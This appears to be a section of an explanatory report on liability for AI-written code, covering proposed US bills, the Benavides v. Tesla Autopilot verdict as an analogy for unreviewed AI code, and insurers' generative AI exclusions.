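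Congress had enacted neither bill by the middle of 2026. The RISE Act sensibly aims to get developers to publish their AI systems' known weaknesses, which professionals need to know to check the systems' work. But it would reduce developers' incentive to correct those weaknesses. The AI LEAD Act would give developers a stronger incentive to correct them, but it might also lead developers to refuse work on medical devices and aircraft, where better software could save lives.

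### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has divided the blame between a driver who trusted an automated system too much and the company that made it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

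Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, failed to monitor their attention well enough, and encouraged them to trust Autopilot too much. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

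Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

An engineer who approves AI-written code without reading it is in a similar position to McGee. Both should have paid attention, but both were using a system that usually works well enough to make attention seem unnecessary. The verdict suggests that a vendor can't rely completely on warnings to stay alert, particularly if its advertising encouraged the opposite. A jury might also find an AI vendor partly liable if it promised customers they could stop reviewing code, whatever its contract required.

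The comparison is imperfect because Tesla made and sold the whole car, which put it in Boeing's position as much as an AI vendor's. Autopilot was also steering the car at the time, while a coding agent finishes its work long before the product reaches a passenger, so a manufacturer has months to find the error.

The amount a manufacturer owes also depends on local law. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensatory damages, so Tesla didn't owe McGee's $86 million. Under Article 13(1) of the European directive, a driver's fault doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to a bystander. Under that rule, the same verdict would have left Tesla owing the full $129 million in compensatory damages, although European courts usually award much less and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

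### What the insurers did

An integrator that can't recover its loss from an AI vendor will normally turn to its own insurer. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that create code. Berkley's exclusion was broader and applied to other kinds of policy, such as those covering directors and professional mistakes.

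Insurers can usually pay for one very large accident, but insurance works badly when many customers have losses at the same time. Insurers therefore worry more that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, from customers in different industries who all thought their risks were unrelated.

Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy may be useful for AI-written code, because an insurer that has to pay for mistakes has reason to examine how a company checks its software before selling it the policy.

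The general liability exclusions may not affect Boeing much, since aircraft manufacturers usually buy specialized aviation insurance and their coverage depends on the wording of those policies. A small company that makes medical devices or drones is more exposed. Its insurer could refuse a claim by arguing that the injury arose out of generative AI, even if an engineer had reviewed the code. The insurer would generally have to prove that the exclusion applied, so whether the company was covered could depend on its records of which code the AI wrote.

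If that company lost a $30 million case, the exclusion and the AI vendor's limit would together leave it owing at least $29.88 million, which would probably bankrupt it. The family might then collect very little from the company that sold the product and would have a strong reason to sue the AI vendor instead. In Illinois, a vendor found 20 percent at fault would generally owe the family no more than its $6 million share, apart from medical expenses. Under the European rules, any liable vendor could have to pay the entire award.
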